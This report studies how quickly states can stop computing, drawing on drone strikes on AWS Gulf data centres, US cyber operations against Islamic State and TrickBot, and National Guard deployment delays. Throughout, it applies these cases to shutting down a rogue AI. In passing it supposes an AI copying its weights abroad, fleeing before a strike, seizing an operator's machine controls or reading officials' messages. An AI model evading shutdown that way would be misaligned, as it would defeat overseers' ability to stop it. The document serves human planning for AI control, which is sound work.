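AWS (2026) recorded the outages in a public status log, which gives a time for every entry:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March, about 12:30 | "Objects" hit the first UAE site and start a fire |
| 1 March, 12:51 | AWS announces that it is investigating problems in the UAE |
| 1 March, 17:41 | AWS reports the fire and says it is waiting for permission to restore power |
| 2 March, 05:56 | AWS reports errors in Bahrain |
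| 2 March, 05:59 | AWS reports new errors in the UAE, where a second site has lost power |
| 3 March, 00:19 | AWS attributes the damage to drone strikes |

The log isn't perfectly consistent. Another entry puts the first loss of power at about 12:00, half an hour before the supposed impact.

News reports generally dated all three strikes to Sunday 1 March. But the second wave came about 17 and a half hours after the first, on Monday morning in the Gulf, when it was still Sunday in Seattle, where AWS has its headquarters. In between, AWS had been advising customers to move their work to its other UAE sites, and those who moved to the one hit in the second wave lost their machines again.

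### What turned the computers off

The drones damaged the buildings and the equipment that delivers power to them. In Bahrain, a drone put the site out of action just by landing nearby. At the first UAE site, the impact also caused sparks and a fire, and firefighters shut off both the outside power supply and the backup generators while they worked. The water used against fires did further damage at some of the sites.

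AWS has not published how much each of these contributed. Its log shows that five hours after the impact at the first site, AWS was waiting for the fire department's permission to turn the power back on, and expected to need several more hours once it had permission. As far as AWS knew, this wait was the main thing keeping the computers off.

The estimate rose to "at least a day" on 2 March and "several months" on 30 April. On 15 September, 198 days after the strike, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in that first zone. It was still trying to recover data from the second UAE site, which a drone had also hit directly. Fire or water damage might explain the difference, but AWS has not said whether it does.

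The strikes took effect within minutes, but Amazon needed half a year to assess the damage, even though its staff could walk around the building. An attacker would have found it far harder to learn whether a particular file, such as a set of model weights, had survived. It was much easier to find out whether the computers were running, because AWS was posting that online every few hours.

### Why losing two of three mattered

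AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections, so that a failure in one zone should not spread to another. According to *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026), the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, which keeps the connections between them fast.

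The protection comes from multiplying small probabilities. If each of three zones has a chance *p* of being out of action at a given moment, and the failures are independent, then:

*Chance that at least two zones are out = 3p²(1 − p) + p³*

With *p* at 1%, the result is about 0.03%, or one in 3,400. The formula doesn't hold if one cause can hit several zones. Separate buildings are a good defence against a burst pipe or a faulty transformer. They are less use against drones, because one that has already crossed the Gulf can easily fly another 100 kilometres, and an attacker with a reason to hit one zone has the same reason to hit the others.

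AWS built its file storage service, S3, to survive the complete loss of one zone, and it kept working normally when the first zone failed on 1 March. After the second zone went down, customers' attempts to store and retrieve files often failed. Machines already running in the undamaged third zone should have carried on, but for a time nobody could start a new machine anywhere in the region. The web page that customers use to manage their machines also broke, which made it harder to move work out.

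Tom's Hardware reports that the outages affected Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank, the ride and delivery company Careem and several payment firms. The log lists SageMaker and Bedrock, which customers use to train and run AI models, among the disrupted services in both countries. There was little disruption outside the region.

AWS restored some services with software fixes alone. By 3 March the management page was working again and customers could store and retrieve new files. They could not retrieve most older files until the buildings were repaired.

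### The later attacks on Bahrain

AWS lost only one of its Bahrain zones in March, and most customers there left over the following weeks. At the start of April, Iranian missiles hit the headquarters of Batelco, a telecoms company whose site housed AWS equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026). AWS lost a second Bahrain zone that month, and the whole region went offline. AWS gives no cause in its log, but the timing is consistent with the missile strike.

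Iran's Revolutionary Guard said on 21 July that it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reported that Bahraini, American and Amazon officials did not respond. Three days later the Guard claimed to have destroyed the remaining buildings, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. The Guard had already said on 2 April that it had destroyed the centre, so either these were different buildings or some of the claims were exaggerated.

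The July missiles cannot have interrupted any service, because the region had been offline since April, but they may have destroyed data that AWS still hoped to recover. In April AWS spoke of restoring the region within months, and in September it gave up on recovering any data stored only in Bahrain. The permanent data loss in Bahrain is therefore weak evidence of the damage one drone can do.

AWS says it will give another update on Bahrain in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). The company is replacing equipment in the UAE but has given no date for reopening. In mid-November its log still listed both regions as disrupted.

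### Easy to hit, easy to leave

Data centres make good targets in most physical respects. They are huge, and their fences, guards and cameras are there to keep out intruders on the ground. An attacker doesn't need to hit the server halls. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told the Financial Times that destroying part of the cooling equipment can be enough to shut a site down completely. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat and shut themselves down when they get too hot, so an attack on the cooling would stop them but probably leave their data intact.

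Most of AWS's customers resumed their operations in other regions, using backups or copies of whatever they could still reach. This is a problem for an attacker who wants to stop a particular program. The drones disabled the buildings for months, but most of the businesses that used them recovered much sooner. Only data that existed nowhere else was permanently lost. A rogue AI with one copy of its weights in another country would have been in the same position as a customer with a good backup.

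### Cutting the power instead

A government can also stop the computers in a building by cutting the electricity supply or getting the operator to switch the machines off.

When the grid fails, batteries carry a data centre for a few minutes while its diesel generators start. After that, it depends on fuel:

*Running time = fuel stored ÷ fuel burned per hour*

A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour. A 20-megawatt data centre would burn about 5,400 litres an hour, so a store of 260,000 litres would last two days. Reserves of a day or two are common, and a site can run for longer if tankers keep arriving. Unless someone also stopped the generators, cutting the grid supply would take longer to shut down a data centre than any of the military responses described so far, except moving forces across an ocean.

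One of the biggest AI data centres, using one gigawatt, would need 270,000 litres of diesel an hour to run on generators, or nine large tankers. Its operator might well choose not to back up the whole site, since a training run can pause and resume. Some large sites generate their own power with gas turbines, so a grid failure might not affect them.

The firefighters in the UAE shut the site down completely by turning off the generators as well. They needed access to the site, the authority to give orders there and someone who knew which switches to use. These are far more common than an air force.

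An operator can do still more without sending anyone to the building. Within 100 minutes of the first impact, AWS had redirected traffic for most of its services away from the damaged zone. It later limited how many new machines customers could start anywhere in the UAE region. Both measures were meant to protect customers, but an operator could use the same controls to isolate an AI and stop it from starting more machines.

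| | Strike | Cutting the grid supply | Switching off by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the computers stop | Minutes after impact | Up to days, while fuel lasts | Seconds to hours |
| Stored data | May survive, hard to check | Survives | Survives, and staff can inspect or erase it |
| Restarting | Months, or never | Hours after power returns | Minutes to hours |
| Harm to others | Staff, neighbours and every customer | Everyone on the same lines | Customers using those machines |
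| Main requirement | A correct location and permission to use force | Control of the supply and the generators | A willing operator whose controls still work |

The operator is the best choice on every row except the last, where a rogue AI might have taken over the software that starts and stops the machines. Staff would then have to go to the building and cut the power by hand. A strike makes sense mainly when nobody friendly can get inside or the owner refuses to help.

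### When an attack on a data centre is lawful

Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker may target an object only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" and destroying it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but most governments treat this definition as binding on everyone. The protocol has no special category for buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. Such a building is a military objective if it meets the definition, but attacking it is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians, including those who use the building, is excessive compared with the expected military gain. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target and giving a warning where possible.

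Iran's best argument for attacking the Bahrain site was the Revolutionary Guard's claim, reported by Tom's Hardware, that AWS hosted American military work there. The general claim that AWS supports the US military has some support. The Pentagon's cloud programme relies on commercial providers, and Claude, which US forces reportedly used in the strikes on Iran, runs on AWS, Kahn notes. The US military's own legal manual would also help Iran's case, because it counts objects that sustain a war effort as military targets, as well as those that contribute to the fighting. Many other governments reject that reading.

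It is hard to show that these particular buildings did any of that work. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor who runs the company Zephr.xyz, told DefenseScoop that sensitive government workloads stay in facilities inside the United States, though he accepted that the strikes may have affected some contractor and non-operational data. If he is right, destroying the Gulf sites gained Iran little or no military advantage, and the attack fails the first test regardless of the harm to banks. However, Gorman has a stake in the system he was defending, and AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy, which suggests that Iran may not have known what the buildings were used for. When there is doubt, the protocol requires attackers to presume that a normally civilian building is civilian.

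Iran's later justifications were weaker. In April the Guard described the attack as retaliation for "assassinations" and called its target companies "espionage" firms, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). The July attack was supposed to avenge American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports. Revenge doesn't make a building a military objective, and the protocol forbids reprisals against civilian buildings. Iran urged employees and people living nearby to leave before the April attacks, which counts as a precaution but doesn't make an unlawful target lawful.

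Weighing the civilian harm is also hard. Deaths, injuries and wrecked buildings clearly count. Lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object" that the law protects, so it isn't settled how a commander should count a bank's lost records or a day without card payments. Whether Iran had any right to use force in the UAE and Bahrain is a separate question.

These rules apply in armed conflict. In peacetime, a government acting against a data centre on its own soil would need powers under domestic law instead, and might find it quicker to order the owner to shut it down.

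### How far the comparison goes

Iran knew roughly what it wanted to hit, and AWS publishes which countries its regions are in, so nobody had to trace a program to a building first. Iran was also attacking other countries' economies during a war, and the loss of banking in Abu Dhabi did not harm Iran. A government striking a data centre at home would cut off its own hospitals and payments and endanger its citizens who work there.

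The customers who left were ordinary companies, acting openly and with AWS's help. Those in Bahrain had about a month between the loss of the first zone and the loss of the second. An AI trying to survive might leave before the first strike, and on a fast link it could copy itself elsewhere in minutes.

On the other hand, most companies can run their software on almost any server, while a large AI model needs specialized chips. After the first strike, customers moving to the undamaged UAE zones already faced delays in getting some types of machine. In *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Justin Copie, whose company sells AWS services, says people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. Losing a very large AI site might therefore slow a rogue AI far more than losing three cloud sites slowed Amazon's customers, even if the AI's weights were safe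 elsewhere. This is untested because no country has yet attacked such a site.

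## Military cyber operations: the 2016 attack on Islamic State's online media

In November 2016 US Cyber Command, the military force that carries out hacking operations, attacked the accounts and servers that Islamic State used to spread propaganda. The opening attack of the campaign, Operation Glowing Symphony, took about six hours. Preparing for it took at least six months, probably including more than five weeks of argument about servers in other countries.

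### From task force to authorization

The National Security Archive has published many of the orders and reviews, with long passages blacked out. Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, used the orders to reconstruct most of this timeline:

| Date in 2016 | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 April | Cyber Command outlines its mission against Islamic State in general terms |
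| 5 May | An order creates a task force, Ares, to develop the tools and carry out the mission |
| 12 September | Planners set out the operation's goals and how they will measure success |
| End of September | Planned start |
| 4 November | Agencies have an agreed plan for notifying others |
| 8 November | An order authorizes the operation |
| 9 November | Cyber Command issues its own detailed order |

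Nakashima (2017) reported the planned September start in *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate*, after interviewing about a dozen current and former officials. The actual start date is still secret. Cyber Command issued its review of the first 30 days on 15 December, so the attack probably began by 15 November, within a week of authorization.

The task force therefore existed for 187 days before it had permission to attack. Preparation took longer than that, because Cyber Command had received its first order to support the war against Islamic State more than a year before the April outline.

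Participants described the work to NPR for WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019). The task force spent the spring and summer getting into the group's network and mapping it. The plan grew out of a discovery by a Marine reservist, whom NPR calls Neil. After months of tracing videos and magazines to their sources, he noticed that the group managed its worldwide distribution through just ten core accounts and servers. Earlier attacks had taken down single servers, but replacements appeared almost immediately.

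Many of the servers also held other people's data. The task force spent months on small missions to prove that it could remove Islamic State's files from a server without disturbing other data, such as hospital records. Defence officials and members of Congress wanted that proof before they would support anything larger, so some of the technical preparation was needed to get approval.

### The dispute over other countries' servers

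The Pentagon listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria that might be hosting the group's material, Nakashima reports. CIA Director John Brennan, Secretary of State John Kerry, FBI Director James Comey and Director of National Intelligence James Clapper all wanted the United States to notify the host governments, especially allies, because they feared losing those countries' help with policing, intelligence and counterterrorism. One former official asked how Americans would react if an ally carried out such an operation on servers in the United States without warning.

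Ashton Carter, the defence secretary, Admiral Michael Rogers of Cyber Command and General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed a requirement to notify other governments. They argued that the military already had the authority to act and that the operation would not harm bystanders. They also worried that a notified government might leak the plan, which could warn Islamic State and reveal American methods to other adversaries. Germany was the hardest case because it was a close ally and had recently learned that the United States had spied on its chancellor's phone.

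The United States eventually notified about 15 countries and acted in five or six of them. At least nine governments heard about an operation that did not affect servers in their countries, which gives some support to the Pentagon's worry about leaks. But planners may not have known in September which countries they would need to operate in.

A second argument was about whether to attack at all in some places. Intelligence agencies were secretly reading some of what the group sent, and they would lose that information if an account were deleted. A former official called this "a classic debate of collect vs destroy" (Volz, 2020, *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*).

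U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* describes what happened when an agency formally objected, or "non-concurred". Cyber Command's leaders first tried to settle the matter with that agency. When that failed, Rogers took it to the defence secretary, and committees of deputies and then of cabinet members met to resolve it. Each mission also needed an intelligence assessment, an estimate of the intelligence that would be gained or lost, a political and military assessment, a legal review and a plan.

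Authorization came 57 days after the September plan, and the operation started at least 39 days later than intended. Volz could not establish how long the dispute itself had lasted, and other problems may have contributed to the delay. The 30-day assessment is inconsistent about how the negotiations affected the operation. One passage says they prevented Cyber Command from doing something, now blacked out, "as originally designed". Another says officials resolved the objections in a way that preserved the timing needed for the desired effect.

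A rogue AI might also run on servers in many countries. Host governments would probably be more willing to help against it than to approve a secret American operation, but someone would still have to contact them. The fear of leaks would remain if the AI could read officials' messages.

### Six hours at the keyboard

On the first night, four teams sat at screens in Fort Meade, Maryland, with more than 80 people in the room. They had chosen a time when the group's members were asleep, an advantage they would not have against software that runs all night. Little happened in the first six minutes because the internet connection was slow. After about 15 minutes, Neil could see that the teams were on pace. Once they controlled the ten core accounts and servers, they spent another five or six hours working through the rest of the list.

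The operators almost got stuck early on because one account required a piece of personal information they did not have. Another 20 or 30 targets depended on getting into that account. An analyst in the room supplied the information at once because he had been studying the account's owner for a year.

Individual actions took seconds, but people made hundreds of decisions one at a time. Automation could shorten the attack stage considerably, but even an instantaneous attack would have saved only six hours out of more than six months.

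### How the group rebuilt

About a month into the campaign, US intelligence officers concluded that its effect had been short-lived at best, because Islamic State had restored the material or moved it to new servers. In its 30-day assessment, Cyber Command called the operation successful and said it had forced the group to spend time and resources, but described some of the effects as temporary. A former defence official told Nakashima that the two sides defined success differently. The military counted a temporary disruption as success, while the intelligence officers considered whether the disruption had lasted.

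U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* describes further missions, and the command extended the operation in July 2017. People who had seen internal reports told NPR that most of Islamic State's media servers were down after six months and that the group had not managed to replace them. It had money but few of the bank cards and reputable email addresses that hosting companies expect from customers.

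The effects of the hacking are hard to separate from those of the war, because American-backed forces were capturing the group's territory and air strikes were killing its editors and cameramen. Evan Kohlmann of Flashpoint, a research company, saw a dip in propaganda from mid-October to January, but this began about three weeks before the operation was authorized. NPR also mentions that the group's magazine *Dabiq* folded, but its last issue had come out in July 2016. The best public evidence in the operation's favour is a study of English-language extremists on Twitter by Audrey Alexander of George Washington University. Martelle points out that activity in Alexander's data had repeatedly fallen and recovered until November 2016, when it dropped and stayed down. But the group's main channel on Telegram, a messaging service, carried on without significant disruption, according to Rita Katz,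 who runs a company that tracks militant websites.

C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* (2020) reports that Cyber Command also collected far more data from the servers than it had expected and had nowhere suitable to store it. A similar lack of storage could matter a great deal in an operation against a rogue AI, because captured records might be the only way to find its other copies.

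### Who may order a cyber attack

In 2016 the main rules for cyber operations came from Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Barack Obama signed in October 2012 and Edward Snowden leaked the following year. It required agencies to consult widely on operations with effects outside the government's own networks, and required the president's approval for those likely to have "significant consequences". The defence secretary could act without that approval against an imminent threat or an attack in progress if there was no time to seek it. This exception probably didn't cover Islamic State's videos, but it might have covered a rogue AI breaking into hospitals or power companies.

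Frustration over Glowing Symphony helped persuade the Trump administration to replace these rules, according to Volz. Their replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) of August 2018, is still classified. It let the Pentagon start some operations without White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, and reduced consultation. That year, Congress separately cleared the way for the defence secretary to authorize some attacks.

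The Biden administration then reviewed the memorandum. WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022) reports that Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, urged the president not to change it because it gave the military "speed and agility". Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reports that Trump's officials planned in late 2025 to re-examine NSPM-13, though its sources warned that the plans might change. No revised version is public. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 did not obviously alter the process, since Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) describes all six of its pillars as mirroring earlier policy.

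Another memorandum, in August 2026, brought in the private sector. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) describes it as a partnership with vetted American companies against foreign criminal organizations. The companies need the government's express written approval before each operation, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a law firm's analysis. Officials would probably need a new legal basis to use the same arrangement against a rogue AI, because it is not a criminal organization.

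Faster approval has limits. If NSPM-13 had been in force in 2016 and had removed the entire delay, the task force would have attacked at the end of September, 148 days after its creation instead of at least 187, a saving of about a fifth. Delegation also does not secure other governments' agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats* argues that the United States will still need allies for access and to keep its operations from conflicting with theirs.

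### TrickBot in 2020

Cyber Command used its new freedom against TrickBot before the 2020 presidential election. TrickBot was a network of at least a million computers that criminals had infected and could control remotely. They used it to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Officials feared an attack on the computers that states use to register voters or report results. Microsoft, also worried about the election, was preparing separate legal action.

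| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2020 | Cyber Command interferes with the criminals' control of infected computers |
| 1 October | It does so again |
| 9 October | The Washington Post reports that Cyber Command was responsible |
| 12 October | Microsoft announces that a US court has let it disable TrickBot's servers |
| 18 October | Microsoft and its partners have disabled 120 of the 128 servers they have identified |
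| May 2021 | Check Point, a security company, ranks TrickBot as the most widespread malicious program |
| February 2022 | The criminals shut TrickBot down themselves |

The second attack, nine days after the first, suggests that the first had not done enough. According to Microsoft's figures, it disabled 62 of the initial 69 servers. The criminals tried to rebuild by adding 59 more within days, but Microsoft and its partners disabled all but one of those.

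The officials who spoke to The Washington Post wanted to distract the network's operators during the weeks around the election and did not expect to destroy the network permanently. No major ransomware attack disrupted the vote, though there might not have been one even without the operation. By late October, US agencies were already warning hospitals about an imminent wave of ransomware linked to the same criminals.

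A few weeks of disruption could be enough when the threat is tied to a fixed date, such as an election. Against a rogue AI, the disruption would help only if engineers used the time to find and remove the remaining copies. The TrickBot timeline also starts with the first known action. Cyber Command has not published when it began preparing, so outsiders cannot calculate the response time.

### Why earlier access decides the speed

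Military hackers can act within hours when they are already inside the target's network and someone can approve the attack quickly. Without access, they must first find a way in, and the time that takes is unpredictable. Obama's 2012 directive warned that an operation might need considerable time and effort if the access and tools for a particular target did not already exist. The cyber units that acted first against Iran in February 2026 presumably had both before Trump gave his order.

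Access must also be maintained. A target may replace a machine, install an update or notice the intruder, and any of these can undo months of work. A National Security Archive analysis describes a continuing investment in capabilities for future and unpredicted targets, which planners must weigh against the chance of discovery.

Governments can prepare this way to attack a rival's military network because they know years in advance that they may want to. They cannot do the same for a rogue AI whose location they don't know. It might be running on rented servers, in a company's data centre or on machines it had broken into the previous night. A route into an Iranian air defence system would be no use unless the AI was running there. The analyst's year of studying one man would not help either, although the AI might depend on people, such as a building administrator, whose routines investigators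 could learn.

Some preparation carries over to later operations. General Paul Nakasone, who led Ares when the operation began, later used the same kind of task force against Russian interference in elections. He said it could bring different specialists together "very rapidly" (as quoted in History News Network's *National Security Archive Releases USCYBERCOM documents which shed new light* (2020)). Officials could also agree on the notification list and the legal review in advance. They might prepare access to equipment common to many data centres, but this would mean keeping security flaws secret that criminals, or the AI, could also find.

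An operator willing to help already has access through its own controls, as AWS did in the Gulf. If the computers are in the United States, the FBI, not Cyber Command, also leads the pursuit of the attacker under the rules for a major cyber incident. Military hackers would be more useful when the operator cannot or will not help, but in those cases they are also least likely to have access to the right machines already, unless the AI is running on a network they were watching for another reason.

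## Sending troops: the US Capitol in 2021, the Gulf in 1990 and NATO's plans

On 6 January 2021 the National Guard took almost four hours to reach the US Capitol from an armory about two miles away, and most of that time was spent waiting for approval. Transport is a much bigger obstacle abroad. In August 1990 American soldiers began landing in Saudi Arabia about a week after Iraq invaded Kuwait, but the war to expel the Iraqis did not start until January 1991.

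Troops are slower than missiles, but they can enter a building and switch off the equipment inside. Many of the largest AI data centres are in the United States, so American soldiers might be only a short drive from one. Strict laws would limit what they could do inside their own country.

### Two miles in almost four hours

On the afternoon of January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump broke into the Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's election victory. The National Guard consists mostly of part-time soldiers who answer to their state's governor. Washington has no governor, so its Guard answers to the president, who has long delegated daily control to the defense secretary. At the time, Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy exercised that control. The Washington Guard's commander, Major General William Walker, therefore depended on two civilians, McCarthy and the acting defense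 secretary, Christopher Miller.

The official timeline from the Department of Defense (2021) gives these times:

| Stage | Start and end | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Capitol Police request to first approval | 13:49 to 15:04 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| First approval to second approval | 15:04 to 16:32 | 1 hour 28 minutes |
| Second approval to departure | 16:32 to 17:02 | 30 minutes |
| Travel to the Capitol | 17:02 to 17:40 | 38 minutes |

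The two approvals took 163 of the 231 minutes, or 71%. With the first, Miller activated the whole Washington Guard, about 1,100 people, to support the city's police. With the second, he let them help clear the Capitol and secure its perimeter.

Accounts differ on when the Guard was first requested. The Capitol Police chief, Steven Sund, said he first asked just before 13:00 and waited 71 minutes for the board that oversees his force to agree, according to the January 6th Select Committee's *DC National Guard Preparation for and Response to January 6th*. The House official he called remembered him first warning that he might ask for the Guard, then formally asking after 14:00. The D.C. National Guard's *Civil Unrest on 6 January 2021 timeline of events* (2021), written the next day, begins with a call from Sund at 14:13. If Sund is right, the response took almost five hours from his first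 request.

The soldiers were also delayed after they arrived. They pulled into the wrong car park, then waited for the Capitol Police to swear them in. One officer put the wait at 20 minutes and another at 45. By then most of the fighting had stopped, and the city police assigned them to guard people under arrest. The Guard and the police finished a perimeter on the west side of the building at 18:14, nearly four and a half hours after Sund called Walker.

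### Why approval was so slow

The orders issued before 6 January lengthened the response, although preparation usually shortens one. During the protests of summer 2020, McCarthy had come to the armory every day and approved missions verbally. This was fast, but a helicopter pilot mistook an order to watch the crowds for an order to fly low and scare them off. McCarthy concluded that he would need a written plan before sending anyone next time.

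He and Miller also worried that Trump might use soldiers to stay in power, or that people who saw soldiers near the Capitol would think he was doing so. In orders issued in the two days before the riot, they barred the Guard from using batons, helmets or body armor without Miller's personal authorization. They also set aside 40 soldiers as a quick reaction force, to use only as a last resort. Walker objected that having to write a plan before sending it meant the force was "no longer quick."

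Some of his officers had quietly prepared anyway. The 40 soldiers had trained for a riot, and Colonel Craig Hunter, the senior officer on the streets, had his troops put riot gear in their vehicles, including the forbidden batons. At 14:12 a soldier watching the news on his phone told Hunter he thought shots had been fired at the Capitol. Five minutes later Hunter told the quick reaction force to get on its bus, and it was ready by 14:50. He also agreed a meeting place with the police. Hunter estimated that 135 soldiers could have been walking towards the Capitol by 15:40 if someone had approved the plan when he reported it.

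McCarthy knew none of this. After Miller's first approval, he spent about 25 minutes assuring members of Congress that the Guard was coming, then drove to police headquarters and spent 20 minutes working on a plan. Walker and Hunter both said they never received the plan. The troops were given the location and police contact that Hunter had already arranged.

The precautions were sensible given what officials feared, but they guarded against only one danger. After an embarrassing false alarm, someone designing rules for an AI incident could easily do the same by requiring another signature, which would delay the next genuine response.

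### The disputed order

Miller thought the 15:04 approval let Walker send the troops at once, and later said he would "love to know" why Walker had not. McCarthy thought the approval left the decision to him. Walker also thought he had to wait for McCarthy, and denied that McCarthy had called him that afternoon.

They disagree even more about what happened at 16:35. McCarthy said that Brigadier General Chris LaNeve, standing beside him, phoned Walker with the order to go. LaNeve said he heard McCarthy give the order himself. McCarthy said he never spoke on that call, and Walker said there was no such call. Walker's note-taker had written LaNeve's name and the meeting place beside 16:37, which supports the Army's account. But the note-taker said he wrote this at 17:09, when the Army's chief of staff, General James McConville, passed the screen of a video call, saw Walker still sitting there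 and told him to go.

The official departure time of 17:02 is seven minutes before that conversation. The January 6th Select Committee put the buses' departure at 17:15, which fits Walker's account better.

The Pentagon's inspector general found in November 2021 that defence officials had not delayed or obstructed the response. He reported that McCarthy called Walker at about 15:05 and again at about 16:35. In *The Harder Right*, Colonel Earl Matthews (2021) accused the report of "myriad inaccuracies". Matthews was Walker's lawyer and sat beside him that day, so he knew a lot about the events but was not neutral. In March 2026 the House Select Subcommittee on January 6 (2026) asked the inspector general to re-examine the delay and issue a corrected report. It pointed out that McCarthy had testified that a member of his staff made the calls.

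The Republican-led subcommittee is highly critical of the earlier, mostly Democratic committee, but both blame the restrictions placed on the Guard for the delay. The earlier committee found no evidence that anyone had delayed the troops on purpose. If the call was never made, that added about half an hour. Restrictions and planning added far more, and nobody disputes that they existed.

### What soldiers may do inside the United States

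The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the federal military to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The president therefore needs that authorization to send regular soldiers on a law enforcement mission. The Act does not cover Guard members under a governor's command, so a governor can send them to a data centre under state law.

No court has decided whether shutting down a rogue AI counts as enforcing the law. Soldiers would probably be acting legally if they helped the owner by supplying engineers and generators. Forcing their way in after the owner refused entry would be compelling a civilian, which is much closer to police work.

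The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, when obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when violence deprives people of their rights and the state cannot or will not protect them. Goitein (2022), in *The Insurrection Act, Explained*, calls it a vague and rarely used law that gives the president broad power but not "a blank check". The act was written for crowds and rebels, and it requires the president to first order the insurgents to disperse and go home, which makes little sense for software. A president might still rely on the obstruction clause if people were helping the AI, or if the AI had disrupted the courts or federal agencies.

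In December 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed another route, a statute that lets the president take control of a state's Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces" to enforce the law. The majority in *Trump v. Illinois* read "regular forces" as the regular military, so the statute probably applies only where that military could legally have enforced the law, according to HSToday's *Supreme Court Blocks National Guard Deployment to Chicago*. Stanford Law School's *Redefining Executive Force After Trump v. Illinois* (2026) warns that the ruling may push presidents towards sending regular troops, because the Insurrection Act is an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act and the Guard statute is not. Just Security sees two routes still open, the Insurrection Act and a claim of inherent constitutional power, but expects the court's reasoning to hinder both.

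These legal steps need not take long on the day. A president can sign a proclamation in a minute, and judges usually rule after the troops have moved. Delay is more likely to come from officials who hesitate because they are unsure of the law, as Walker did. McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, wants Congress to replace the outdated laws with a single statute that has enforceable limits and review by judges. A clearer law might also help officials act sooner.

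Pentagon rules let commanders respond to a request from local officials without waiting for approval, to save lives or prevent suffering or great damage to property. They may not use this power to compel civilians. A second, narrower rule lets them put down a large and unexpected civil disturbance when local authorities have lost control and commanders cannot get the president's permission in time.

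An officer asked to help evacuate a burning data centre could rely on the first rule. Seizing the building from its owner would probably fall outside both rules, unless the AI had caused a riot.

Walker thought about sending his troops without permission. His note-taker remembered him asking, "Should we just deploy now and resign tomorrow?" Walker said he would have sent them if not for the two letters restricting the Guard. Miller, who had signed one of the letters, later said Walker should have gone ahead. A commander who has just received written limits is unlikely to assume that his superiors want him to ignore them.

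### The Guard's new response forces

The Guard now has larger forces on notice. The National Guard Bureau's *National Guard Response Force Implementation* (2025) ordered the 50 states and three territories to have a response force of up to 500 people ready by 1 April 2026. About a quarter of each force must be prepared to deploy in 8 hours, half in 12 and the rest in 24. Star Tribune's *Pentagon readying thousands of Guard ‘reaction forces’ as U.S. mission widens* puts the planned total at 23,500 troops.

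For a state with 500, that means 125 soldiers ready to leave after eight hours, before the drive. The quick reaction force on 6 January was on its bus about half an hour after Hunter's call because its members were already on duty together. Members of the new forces have civilian jobs and must first get to their units. Washington has separate arrangements, and the response to a repeat of 2021 there would probably be faster because Guard members already patrol the city. In November 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, approved another 60 vehicles for them (Parks, 2026, *Hegseth expands National Guard patrols in DC with military vehicles and boats*).

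The required training is mostly in crowd control, with batons, shields, Tasers and pepper spray, but states may add to it. Hawaii's force of more than 500 also trained in site security and protecting critical infrastructure, according to DVIDS's *Hawaiʻi National Guard Modernizes its National Guard Response Force* (2026). That is fairly close to the training troops would need to guard a data centre, but it wouldn't teach them how to shut one down.

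The Guard's computer specialists may be more useful inside the building. According to the *2027 Posture Statement* (Nordhaus, 2026), the Guard has 3,900 cyber operators, many with experience at technology companies, and in 2025 it activated more than 400 to deal with intrusions into state and local government networks. General Steven Nordhaus, who heads the National Guard Bureau, was asking Congress for money. His statement doesn't give the time any of these teams took to arrive.

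### Paratroopers within 18 hours

The US Army's fastest large ground unit for use abroad is a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Its first battalion must be able to take off within 18 hours of notice. The division's brigades take turns on alert, and the soldiers at the highest readiness must be back at the base within two hours of a call. Their equipment is already packed, and an airfield is next to the base.

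On 31 December 2019 a crowd attacked the US embassy in Baghdad. About 750 of these paratroopers left for Kuwait within the 18 hours, and the rest of the brigade followed over several days.

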